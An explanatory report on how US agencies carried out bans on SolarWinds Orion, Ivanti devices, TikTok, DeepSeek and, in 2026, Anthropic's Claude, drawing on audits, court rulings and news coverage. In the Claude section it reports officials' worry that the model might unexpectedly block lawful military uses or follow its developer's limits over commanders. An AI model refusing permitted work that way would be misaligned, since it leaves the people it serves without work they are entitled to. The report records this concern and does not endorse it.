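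The government treated SolarWinds as the victim of a crime, so it accepted a clean version of Orion. Doing the same for Kaspersky would have made little sense, because no update could have made the government trust the company.

### Intruders who no longer needed Orion

Attackers who entered a network through Orion could give themselves other ways back in. They used the high-level privileges they gained there to abuse the systems that check users' identities, which let them read email and other data in Microsoft's cloud. An intruder with a working account or a stolen password can keep using it after an agency disconnects the Orion server.

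The original directive required agencies to assume that the attackers had compromised every machine Orion monitored, rebuild those machines, and change all the passwords stored in Orion. For a large department, this could have meant rebuilding much of its network. In January, CISA replaced that instruction with a requirement to investigate first. An agency that could not investigate had to assume that the attackers had got in, report this to CISA, and find a company that could examine its systems.

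Evicting the attackers took months, even though agencies had disconnected Orion in days. CISA ordered this next stage on 22 April 2021. Agencies with evidence of deeper intrusion received detailed instructions and had until noon on 16 July, 215 days after the original order, to carry them out. An agency that couldn't meet the deadline had to send CISA a plan with a later completion date. In June CISA reported that several agencies still had work to do.

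GAO concluded that CISA's efforts gave "a degree of confidence" that the attackers had been evicted, but that they might still have undiscovered access (quoted in House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response*, 2022).

Poor records were a large part of the problem. Six agencies told GAO that they didn't have enough data to establish what had happened on their networks. Some agencies kept activity logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none. SolarWinds had started sending out the tampered updates in March 2020, about nine months before the directive. On the day of the order, a 180-day log would have gone back only to mid-June, and a 90-day log only to September. An agency that copied its Orion servers perfectly that Sunday night might still have had no record of the attackers' first weeks on its network.

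For some victims, disconnecting Orion also would not have closed the attackers' original entry point. Wales told the Senate that these victims' Microsoft email systems had been under attack before SolarWinds distributed the back door, and that investigators didn't know how the attackers had entered.

CISA formally closed the directive in January 2026, more than five years after issuing it (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*). The agency said the directive had achieved its objectives and its requirements were out of date, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. The closing date is poor evidence of when the work ended, because CISA closed ten directives at once, including one from 2019.

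### The Ivanti order of 2024

In early 2024 CISA issued another order to disconnect a product within days. Ivanti Connect Secure lets employees connect to their office network remotely, and a companion product, Policy Secure, controls which users and devices may join the network. On 10 January Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws that attackers could use to get past the login checks.

On 19 January CISA told agencies to apply temporary protections, list every copy they had, and remove only those that showed signs of a break-in (CISA, 2024). Attackers then found ways around the protections. On Wednesday 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect every copy by 11:59 p.m. on Friday and to report back by the following Monday (CISA, *Supplemental Direction V1*, 2024).

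This was again a suspension, since agencies could return a device to service after resetting it to factory settings, rebuilding it with updated software, and replacing the passwords, keys and certificates connected to it. They also had to assume that attackers had compromised the network accounts linked to the devices, and to reset the passwords for those accounts twice by 1 March. CISA added on 9 February that a skilled attacker might be able to stay hidden in a device even through a factory reset.

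CISA officials told reporters that about 15 civilian agencies used the Ivanti products, according to Greig's *All federal civilian agencies ordered to disconnect at-risk Ivanti products by Friday*. There is no public count of how many met the deadline. A week after it passed, CISA used *Supplemental Direction V2* to tell any agency that had not yet disconnected its devices to do so immediately. Some agencies may have been late, or CISA may have been restating the rule. CISA also promised senior officials a report by 1 June 2024 on agencies' progress and unfinished work, but it does not appear to have published one. TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant* does not include the Ivanti directive among the ten closed, so it may still have been open in January 2026.

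Chris DeRusha, then the government's chief information security officer, gave the best public example of a fast response. He said that one very large agency had moved 100,000 people from Ivanti to a different kind of remote-access service in five days, MeriTalk reported. The agency's leaders approved the change even though its technology chiefs had warned them that it could disrupt services. DeRusha didn't name the agency, and he was speaking at an event run by Zscaler, which sells such services. But if his account is right, an agency can within a week replace a tool that its whole workforce depends on, provided that a substitute is ready to buy and its leaders accept some disruption.

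The most detailed evidence comes from the military, which CISA's order didn't cover. The command that defended the Pentagon's networks issued nine Ivanti orders of its own between 9 January and 26 February 2024, starting ten days before CISA acted. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025) examined five of the 45 organisations that manage parts of those networks and found that they had generally complied, with one serious exception.

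In that case, officials told the command that they had no Ivanti remote-access devices before they had officially passed the orders on to the people who were using some. Staff there heard about the orders anyway but missed the devices, because their inventory listed them under another manufacturer, Juniper. The devices stayed in use until the command stepped in. The public version of the audit blacks out the organisation's name and does not show how long this took.

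The command then let the organisation keep using the devices until it could replace them, provided it took certain precautions. The organisation did not take every precaution, and DoD OIG found that nobody had a process for checking. DoD OIG recommended that future orders list, as far as possible, every current, previous and alternative name of a product, and that the Pentagon update its inventories when products change. The audit came out on 4 June 2025, more than a year after the last of the nine orders.

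## How well did the bans on TikTok and DeepSeek on government devices work?

The TikTok ban largely worked at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where auditors examined it closely. But more than 2,800 IRS phones could still open TikTok's website over four months after the deadline, and more than half of the contract documents the auditors reviewed lacked the required clause. The ban ended in August 2026, after TikTok's US business changed owners.

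DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, which makes a ban on it much harder to define than a ban on TikTok. US agencies and states began banning it one at a time in January 2025. In July 2026 Homeland Security ordered all civilian agencies to remove it, but no single order covers the whole federal government. There appear to be no public figures on how much DeepSeek software agencies have found or removed.

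### What agencies had to do about TikTok

TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and Chinese law can require companies to help the country's intelligence services. US officials feared that the Chinese government could use the app to obtain Americans' data. Congress passed the No TikTok on Government Devices Act in December 2022, and a White House budget office memo of 27 February 2023 listed the tasks required to carry it out.

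Agencies had to do most of the technical work in the first 30 days, by 29 March. They had to delete TikTok, block traffic to it, stop anyone from reinstalling it, and set up a process for deciding on exceptions. An agency that could not meet the deadline because of its work had to tell the government's chief information officer beforehand. The contract deadlines were day 90 (28 May) and day 120 (27 June).

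Young told agencies to limit exceptions to cases where TikTok was critical to their mission and no alternative would work. They had to record each exception's reason and duration, and how they would keep sensitive data away from the app. Within 120 days, they had to report how many exceptions they had approved for national security, law enforcement and security research. Agencies did not have to report activities under Title 50, the part of the U.S. Code that covers much intelligence work, so the budget office would not have had a complete count.

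The ban also covered contractors' equipment if a government contract required its use, but not equipment a contractor happened to buy while doing the work. The budget office does not appear to have published a government-wide total from agencies' notices of completion.

### The tax investigators' phones

The best evidence on compliance comes from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. Its first review, *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023), covered the 30-day tasks.

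IRS managers said that the agency had always blocked TikTok on its computers. In October 2022, two months before the act, it also blocked the website on 6,300 mobile devices. On 1 June 2023 the auditors tested devices at offices in Kentucky, Maryland and Texas. The block worked on the computers and phones of all staff outside Criminal Investigation, the division that investigates tax crimes.

Criminal Investigation managed its own phones, using software from a different supplier. TIGTA found that more than 2,800 of them could open TikTok's website and that about 900 of the division's employees could reach it from their computers. The auditors raised the problem on 13 April, two weeks after the deadline. A month later the division's chief told staff to find and remove the app. As of August the division had neither blocked the website nor requested an exception.

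The division's officials told the auditors that they didn't need TikTok on their phones, because they had another way to reach it when an investigation required it. The IRS still rejected TIGTA's recommendation to block the site on all the phones. It planned instead to have a process for considering exceptions by January 2024, about ten months after the deadline for creating one. TIGTA objected that an exception for every phone in the division would be the kind of blanket exemption that the memo forbade.

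The auditors also found 23 phones that communications staff used to monitor social media and that could open TikTok's website and download its app. The IRS called these phones "unmanaged" and had not applied its usual controls to them because they never connected to its network. Their users probably had more reason than most IRS employees to open TikTok. After TIGTA's warning in May, the IRS told the users not to search TikTok and had each of them confirm in writing that they had not downloaded the app. In August it put the phones under the same management software as its other phones.

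About 770 people used their own phones for IRS work, and the agency maintained that the ban did not apply to those phones. It argued that the memo never mentioned personal phones and that controlling what employees did on their own devices would violate their constitutional rights. The IRS had not asked the budget office about this. When TIGTA asked, the office replied that the ban covered any device used for an agency's work. The IRS eventually agreed to consult the budget office and make any changes by October 2024, 19 months after the original deadline.

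Treasury had also listed 26 sites and apps connected with ByteDance that its agencies should block. On 1 June, IRS computers blocked 25 of them, but IRS phones blocked only five. The true gap may have been smaller, because the auditors could not find a working website or current app for nine of the 26. The IRS started fixing the problem as soon as the auditors pointed it out.

These numbers cover devices that could reach TikTok, and TIGTA did not establish how many people had used them to do so. FedScoop's *IRS has compliance issues with government TikTok ban, report finds* described the agency as largely compliant outside Criminal Investigation. That seems fair, but one agency's record is weak evidence about the rest of the government, and the IRS had started earlier than the law required. An agency that started in March 2023 with no central control over its phones could easily have done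 worse.

The audit also gives some reason to doubt the notices of completion, which were due by 28 May. Investigators' phones could still open the website on that date, so any notice that declared the work finished across the Treasury Department by then would have been wrong.

### Deleting an app and blocking a website

An agency that manages its phones centrally can use software to list the apps on each one, delete TikTok and prevent anyone from reinstalling it. But TikTok is also a website, which people can open in a browser without installing anything. To prevent that, the agency has to block connections to TikTok's internet addresses.

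A filter on the agency's network can block the website on an office computer. A phone on a mobile carrier's network bypasses that filter, so the agency has to install a block on the phone or route the phone's traffic through its own systems. The instruction that Criminal Investigation sent its staff in May covered the app, but the website remained accessible.

The 900 employees with computer access reached TikTok a third way, through another company's software that they opened in a browser. Officials told TIGTA that they didn't plan to request an exception because this software did not directly connect IRS devices to TikTok. The other company's computers presumably fetched the pages and passed them on, in which case a filter looking for TikTok's addresses would have detected only a connection to that company.

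The officials' argument was reasonable, since the main worry was that ByteDance would collect government data, and an intermediary can hide the user's identity and device. But if each agency may decide for itself whether the ban covers indirect connections, two agencies with the same software could report different results. The IRS agreed to ask the budget office whether the arrangement was allowed.

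People can use an AI model by the same routes: the developer's app, the developer's website, or another company's product that sends their questions to the model. Deleting the app blocks only the first route.

### Contracts without the clause

TIGTA's second review, *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2024), checked whether the IRS had met the deadlines for contracts. A procurement rule published on 2 June 2023 required a standard clause that barred contractors from having or using TikTok on equipment used for government work. The review examined 216 contracts, invitations to bid and contract extensions that the IRS signed between that day and 16 August. The clause was missing from 118 (55%).

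Extensions lacked the clause most often, in 50 of 53 cases, compared with 68 of the 163 contracts and invitations to bid. Staff who extend a contract probably tend to reuse its existing terms, which would make a new clause easy to forget.

The 55% figure may exaggerate the lasting problem, because the auditors started counting on the day the rule came out, and IRS procurement managers did not brief their staff on it until 21 June. But two contracts that lacked the clause came later, almost a month after it became compulsory, and a second check meant for contracts worth more than $10 million missed the omission in four of them.

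IRS officials accepted that 98 of the 118 documents should have contained the clause. They disputed the other 20 because those contracts were outside the industries on a list Treasury had issued to help staff spot relevant work. TIGTA pointed out that Treasury had never meant the list to be complete. The auditors also found seven contracts for social media or recruiting that might have involved TikTok and that the IRS had not identified in its own review. Under one of them, the contractor was to support the agency's recruiting across "the full range of social media networks".

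If a contract lacked the clause, the IRS may have had no contractual right to stop the contractor from using TikTok, although the omission doesn't prove that the contractor used it.

### How the TikTok ban ended

In September 2025 President Trump approved a plan to move TikTok's US business into a joint venture with mostly American owners. The deal closed in January 2026 and left ByteDance with a 19.9% stake. Congress didn't repeal the 2022 act, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the act no longer applied to the American version of the app.

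On 3 February, the office advised the White House that the ban would lapse if the risks behind it had gone. On 10 March, it accepted a letter from the joint venture's chief lawyer as showing that they had. The White House then told employees of executive agencies that they could download TikTok to their official devices if their agency allowed it. The administration had already opened TikTok accounts when the formal repeal came, as NOTUS's *Federal Employees Can Use TikTok Again* reported. Vought (2026), *Rescission of M-23-13*, a three-sentence memo of 10 August, withdrew the budget office's instructions after almost three and a half years. For at least 25 days before the repeal, the White House had allowed downloads that those instructions still prohibited.

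The legal argument depended on what "TikTok" meant in the act, which banned "the social networking service TikTok" and any successor "developed or provided by" ByteDance or a company it owned. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) rejected the idea that the new version was covered simply because it had the same name and functions. The office reasoned that a copycat app from an unrelated developer would not be covered either, so Congress must have meant a TikTok that ByteDance developed or provided.

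The office thought the new version did not meet that test. The joint venture provided the service and was retraining TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which videos people see, on American users' data. Because the algorithm was the app's most important component, the office concluded that attributing the current code to ByteDance would be wrong. It also read "owned" to mean control, and ByteDance's minority stake did not give the company control.

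A reasonable argument against this reading is that a later law, which threatened to ban TikTok for the general public, contains an explicit exception for a sale of this kind, while the 2022 act does not. Congress may therefore have wanted a stricter rule for government devices. The office acknowledged that comparing the two laws could support either reading, but thought that the ordinary meaning of ownership and the purpose of both laws favoured its own.

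The opinion relied on the joint venture's description of its own security and retraining, and it cites no government test of the new software. The National Security Agency had examined the cleaned-up version of SolarWinds Orion before CISA let agencies install it. The office would not normally run such a test itself, because it was giving legal advice on facts supplied to it, but its advice led the government to allow the app back.

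The ban for contractors was a separate rule. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23* shows that it was still part of the procurement rules in 2025, and Vought's memo did not mention it. The contract clause uses the act's definition of TikTok, so the new reading of the act should free contractors from the ban too, but the clause may stay in many contracts until someone removes it. Lifting state bans also requires separate decisions. The North Dakota Governor's Office announced that it had lifted that state's 2022 ban, though agencies there must still request access and pass a security review.

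### DeepSeek, one agency at a time

DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and is based in Hangzhou. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also created High-Flyer, a hedge fund that is reportedly DeepSeek's only funder, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Few people outside the AI industry had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, when its cheap and capable models set off a sharp fall in technology shares.

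The US Navy told its personnel in late January not to use DeepSeek, and NASA barred it from agency devices and networks about a week later. By March, bureaus of the Commerce Department had also banned it from their devices, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. Reuters could not establish how far the bans extended across the government.

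States moved at a similar speed. Texas acted first. New York banned DeepSeek's app on state-managed devices and networks on 10 February, and Virginia followed on 11 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order covered contract workers as well as employees. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* records that the order applied to state-owned and leased devices and to state networks across the executive branch.

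These bans were quick because each leader only had to instruct their own staff. But employees of an agency that had issued no instruction could keep using DeepSeek, and nobody was responsible for counting the agencies that had acted.

To fill the gap, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, members of the House intelligence committee, introduced a bill in February 2025 to ban DeepSeek from federal devices. A Senate bill was closely modeled on the TikTok act and gave the Office of Management and Budget the same 60 days to write standards. Senator Josh Hawley had already proposed a much broader measure to separate American and Chinese AI development, according to Wiley Connect's *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Triggers a Wide U.S. Policy Response*.

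Congress did pass a narrower measure in December 2025, as part of the defence act for fiscal 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that TechCrunch described it as aimed at DeepSeek on the national security systems used for intelligence. Most civilian agencies' systems were therefore still subject only to each agency's own decisions.

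### The civilian order of July 2026

That changed on 24 July 2026, when Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, a supply-chain exclusion order under the 2018 law. He signed it after a recommendation from the council of agencies that the law created. Under the TikTok memo, agencies were to report concerns about other apps to the same council.

The order requires all federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates at once. They must also "immediately" remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on them, from their systems or seek an exception. The order does not cover national security systems or the special systems for the most tightly restricted intelligence. So as of December 2026, no binding order covers the entire federal government.

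An agency head could approve an exception to the TikTok ban without asking anyone outside the agency. For a DeepSeek exception, an agency must apply to CISA in writing within 60 days and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of its work. This should prevent a repeat of the IRS's months of indecision, provided that CISA knows which agencies have DeepSeek.

The public did not learn of the order for almost three months. Reuters' *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reported it on 19 October, and the government formally published it the next day, 88 days after Mullin signed it. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also described it as an existing order that had only just become public. If the 60 days for requesting exceptions ran from the signature, they ended on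 22 September, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny noted that the published notice doesn't specify how to count them.

Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a software company that had built a product on DeepSeek may not have known until October that its government customers had to remove it. The Acronis order of 2025 had also taken weeks to reach contractors. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the Acronis order applied to agencies that chose to adopt it as well as to those it bound. This made it even more important for suppliers to find the order.

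### Australia's single order

Australia dealt with DeepSeek much faster than the United States did. On 4 February 2025, its Department of Home Affairs directed government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices and to prevent anyone from using or installing them. The direction did not bind government-owned corporations such as Australia Post, but it gave Australia one rule for nearly all of its central government more than 17 months before the United States had one for its civilian agencies.

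The difference was largely due to the legal power each department used. Home Affairs could issue a compulsory security direction under rules that already applied to those bodies. Homeland Security could have used a binding operational directive, as it did against Kaspersky, but it chose the slower exclusion process, possibly because an exclusion order also applies to contractors.

A single order also makes it possible to calculate a single compliance rate. But a rate based on agencies' own reports will have the same weakness as the Kaspersky figures.

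### Which copies of DeepSeek the bans cover

DeepSeek's app and website send users' questions to servers in China. But copies of the published weights can run without contact with DeepSeek. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their cloud services in January 2025, and an agency could run it on its own servers.

In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Developers can also train a different model on DeepSeek's answers without copying any weights, a technique called distillation.

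The bans differ in how many of these versions they cover. The table gives the most likely reading of their main terms.

| Ban | What it names | Original weights on US computers | Weights retrained by another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Virginia, 2025 | DeepSeek's application | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Senate bill | DeepSeek's application, and successors from High-Flyer or a company it owns | Unclear | Probably not covered |
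| Australia, 2025 | DeepSeek's products, applications and web services | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Homeland Security, 2026 | DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on them | Covered | Probably covered |

The state bans made sense as a response to the app. States were mainly concerned that China's government could obtain the data people typed into it, and a copy of the model running in Virginia doesn't send that data to China. So an employee who used DeepSeek through an American cloud service could have complied with both the wording and the purpose of the ban.

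The Senate bill shares the TikTok act's wording and would probably have the same limits. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it would ban the DeepSeek application and any successor "developed or provided by High Flyer or an entity owned by High Flyer". If the government applied the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning about TikTok, the bill would not cover an American company's retrained version of DeepSeek's weights, because that would be the company's own product. A successor application from a company that Liang controlled directly, rather than through the hedge fund, might also fall outside the definition.

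Homeland Security's order is much broader. It covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which plainly includes a chatbot that sends questions to an American-hosted copy of R1. It probably includes R1 1776 as well, because Perplexity made it from DeepSeek's weights. Mullin signed the order eight days after the Office of Legal Counsel decided that retraining helped make TikTok a different product. The two positions don't conflict legally, since they concern different texts, but they show that a ban's reach depends heavily on whether it covers software developed *by* a company or software developed *using* its work.

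Distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers, are a harder case. A company might train its model on a million answers from DeepSeek, or on a collection of web pages that happens to include a few. It isn't clear how many answers it would take for the company to have developed its model "using" DeepSeek. Distillation is common enough for this to matter. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of using distillation on a huge scale to copy abilities from American models.

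Most of the risks Homeland Security listed come from DeepSeek's own services. Bot Mutiny quotes the department's concerns about servers in China, the personal information DeepSeek collects when people open accounts, and serious flaws in the iPhone app. None of these applies to the model's weights on an American computer. But the department also warned that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That risk would remain wherever the model ran, and it is the best justification for the order's wider scope.

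The wider scope makes compliance much harder to check. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, identified other companies' products as a major tracking problem. The order encourages agencies to monitor their internet traffic and record unusual activity until they finish the removal. This monitoring could reveal use of DeepSeek's app, because the app contacts DeepSeek's servers. But a copy of the model on an American cloud service would produce traffic to the cloud company, which the agency may use for many other purposes, and a copy on the agency's own machine might produce no outside traffic at all.

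An agency could search its computers for the model's weights. An exact copy of a published file has a known digital fingerprint, as the tampered Orion file did. But retraining the model, or compressing it to run on a smaller computer, which people do routinely, changes the numbers in the file and therefore the fingerprint. The agency would then have to rely on the file's name and records, question its suppliers, or test whether the model behaved like DeepSeek's. Some suppliers may not know whether their products contain the model, as with the Kaspersky code inside other companies' firewalls.

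## What happened when US agencies were ordered to stop using Claude?

Several civilian departments cut off their staff's access to Claude by the next working day after the order. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) restored access about five weeks later, after a federal judge blocked the order. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, moved the deadline twice and seems to have needed about seven months. Nobody appears to have published a count of the systems that used Claude or of the agencies and contractors that finished removing it.

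### A dispute over military uses

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

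The Pentagon insisted that it would use Claude lawfully and would not accept supplier limits stricter than the law. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official argued that it was often unclear what the two prohibitions covered. The official said it would be unworkable to negotiate each use with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block one.

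Anthropic said it wanted only narrow assurances on those two points. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that the Pentagon's last offer contained legal wording that would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the company's limits reasonable and said language models weren't ready for fully autonomous weapons.

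The Pentagon worried that Claude would follow its developer's restrictions when a commander wanted something else. The order did not rest on a finding that Claude was misaligned, which helps explain why officials could tolerate a long phase-out. On 7 March, eight days after the order, Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude in its war with Iran. Officials would have found that hard to justify if they had thought the model might turn against its users.

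### Who had six months to comply

In a social media post on Friday 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, then added a six-month phase-out period. News reports differed on which agencies the phase-out covered. O'Brien and Toropin wrote that most agencies had to stop at once and only the Pentagon had six months, while Defense One (2026) interpreted the period as covering civilian agencies too.

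Trump's wording favours Defense One's reading. Fortune (2026) quotes him as giving the six months to "Agencies like the Department of War who are using Anthropic's products, at various levels". (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The plural "agencies" means the Pentagon can't have been the only one, but "like" could cover any agency that used Claude, or only those that depended on it as heavily as the military did.

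Agencies had to decide for themselves how to comply, and their responses differed. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, stopped using Claude shortly after Trump's post. NASA said it would meet "the six-month phase out requirement", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. HHS disabled its Claude accounts but was still waiting the following Monday for detailed guidance about other software that relied on Claude.

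The phase-out also required Anthropic's help, because Claude would stop working if the company ended the service. In his announcement, Hegseth told Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

### The first week in civilian agencies

On the day of the order, the General Services Administration took Anthropic off its main list of pre-negotiated contracts and off USAi.gov, a site where agencies can try out AI models, as FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported. As with Kaspersky, these removals did not end any existing use.

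By Monday 2 March, the State Department, the Treasury and HHS had all said they were stopping their use of Claude. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026) adds the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the two mortgage companies it oversees, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These were the agencies' own announcements, and some described a process that had only begun. The State Department, for example, said it was "taking immediate steps" to comply.

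HHS is the best-documented case. It had offered Claude to all its staff in December 2025, under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year. According to The Hill, the department's AI leaders received notice of the shutdown less than an hour after Trump's post. Thousands of employees then had a few hours to save their work. One agency leader complained that "there was no spin-down time" and said people had lost chats and code.

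Some of that loss was probably temporary. HHS promised in an internal email on the first day that it would preserve users' history, and when access returned in April, staff were told that their old conversations had come back too.

HHS also hadn't cut off all access to Claude. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, has its own AI platform, Elsa, which gave staff a choice of models. An employee there told NOTUS (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*) that Claude was still available through Elsa just after the email announcing the shutdown. A banner on an internal website said that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's main model, but that both would remain available for the time being. HHS asked its divisions to identify which of their applications depended on Claude and what could replace it, but told them not to make any changes yet.

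The most quotable date, 2 March, applies to the department's own Claude accounts and is little evidence about Claude inside other software. The IRS had the same problem with TikTok, which investigators could still open in a browser after the agency had dealt with the app.

Switching was easy where agencies already had another model. The State Department moved StateChat, an in-house chatbot that thousands of its staff used, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A person who knew the system told FedScoop that the order vindicated the department's decision to build it on several models. At the Treasury, about 100 engineers who had been using Anthropic's products to write software moved to Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, and began testing xAI's Grok. A spokesman said the change had "proceeded easily".

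Some of the quickest agencies had little to remove. The Office of Personnel Management was still trying Claude out in a test environment. NASA, which took the longer deadline, listed Claude in its records for two chatbots, one in a pilot at a space flight centre and one planned at a research centre. It wasn't clear that either had a second model ready.

A replacement that works for drafting emails may be much worse at harder jobs. The Food and Drug Administration employee said there was "no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work, and that losing it would wipe out 18 months of effort. That is one anonymous person's view, but in their announcements the agencies said only that staff have a different tool, not whether it works as well.

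The announcements also came from agencies willing to discuss what they had done. The departments of Veterans Affairs, Energy, Homeland Security, Labor and the Interior did not answer FedScoop's questions about their plans. FedScoop searched the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it called almost certainly an undercount. The inventories leave out the Pentagon, national security uses and most research, and some entries don't name the model. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, so anyone using the inventories as a checklist would have missed the 100 engineers who used it there.

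### The injunction and Claude's return

The administration gave a legal basis only several days after the order. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026) explains that the administration had designated the company a supply-chain risk under both section 3252 of Title 10, the Pentagon's own power to exclude a supplier, and section 4713 of Title 41, part of the 2018 law that Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek.

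Anthropic therefore brought its challenges in two courts. It challenged Trump's instruction and the section 3252 designation before Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco. It challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under that law.

Lin ruled first, on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post. She wrote that the record strongly suggested that the official reasons were a pretext for "unlawful retaliation". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred 17 agencies from enforcing Trump's instruction or any measures they had taken in response to it. It also barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's announcement or the section 3252 designation. The government had to certify by 6 April that it was complying.

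Lin gave the government a week before the injunction took effect. On the last day, the Justice Department gave notice that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). But it did not ask the appeals court to suspend the injunction in the meantime, so agencies had to obey it.

GSA (2026) announced that it was returning Anthropic to its contract list and would offer the company's models in its own chat service. Swift's *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (2026) reports that by 6 April, federal workers who had lost Claude were hearing that they could log back in. TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'* (2026) names HHS as one of the agencies that emailed workers to tell them this.

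Neither article establishes whether the State Department and the Treasury went back to Claude. The injunction stopped the government from enforcing a ban but didn't require agencies to resume using Claude, so an agency that had moved to Codex and liked it could stay there.

Anthropic won in court within a month, and agencies could reverse the removal in days; HHS only had to reopen its accounts. When a judge first ruled on Kaspersky's lawsuits in 2018, agencies had already reported removing its products. An agency that had replaced a router to get rid of Kaspersky code would have been unlikely to reinstall the old one.

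### The Pentagon's deadline

The military's removal deadline moved from 27 August to 29 September, and the order took months to pass down the chain of command. Most of the dates below come from memos that Breaking Defense reporters obtained for *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they required | Days left until 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
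| 27 February | Hegseth | Removal within six months, by 27 August | 214 |
| 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer | Removal within 180 days, by 2 September | 207 |
| 2 April | Davies, in a second memo | Removal within 180 days, by 29 September | 180 |
| 21 May | The Air Force | Its own order to carry out Davies's instruction | 131 |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory | Contractors to report any use by 1 August and end it by 1 September | 82 |

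Davies's second memo was almost identical to her first, but it omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". She issued it on 2 April, the day Lin's injunction was due to take effect. Breaking Defense gives no reason for the change, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The department probably wanted an order that would survive the injunction, since Lin had blocked one of the two designations but had expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other AI suppliers. If so, the lawsuit delayed the removal deadline by 27 days, because Davies restarted the 180-day period when she reissued the memo.

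The Air Force then took 49 days to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory sent contractors the formal notice another 49 days later. By then, more than half of the Pentagon's 180 days had passed.

The laboratory also set its deadline four weeks before the Pentagon's, to leave time for paperwork and contract changes. A contractor that first learned of the requirement from the July notice therefore had 54 days to find and remove Claude, less than a third of the time the Pentagon had allowed. Some contractors had received earlier notices, and any that followed the news had known since February that some kind of requirement was coming. But a government contractor usually can't change what it has promised to deliver because of a news report. In March, Goodwin advised contractors to wait for written changes to their contracts and "resist the urge" to act on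 media reports.

The delay was only partly administrative. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, estimated in mid-March that the military needed over a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who had led the dispute with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it.

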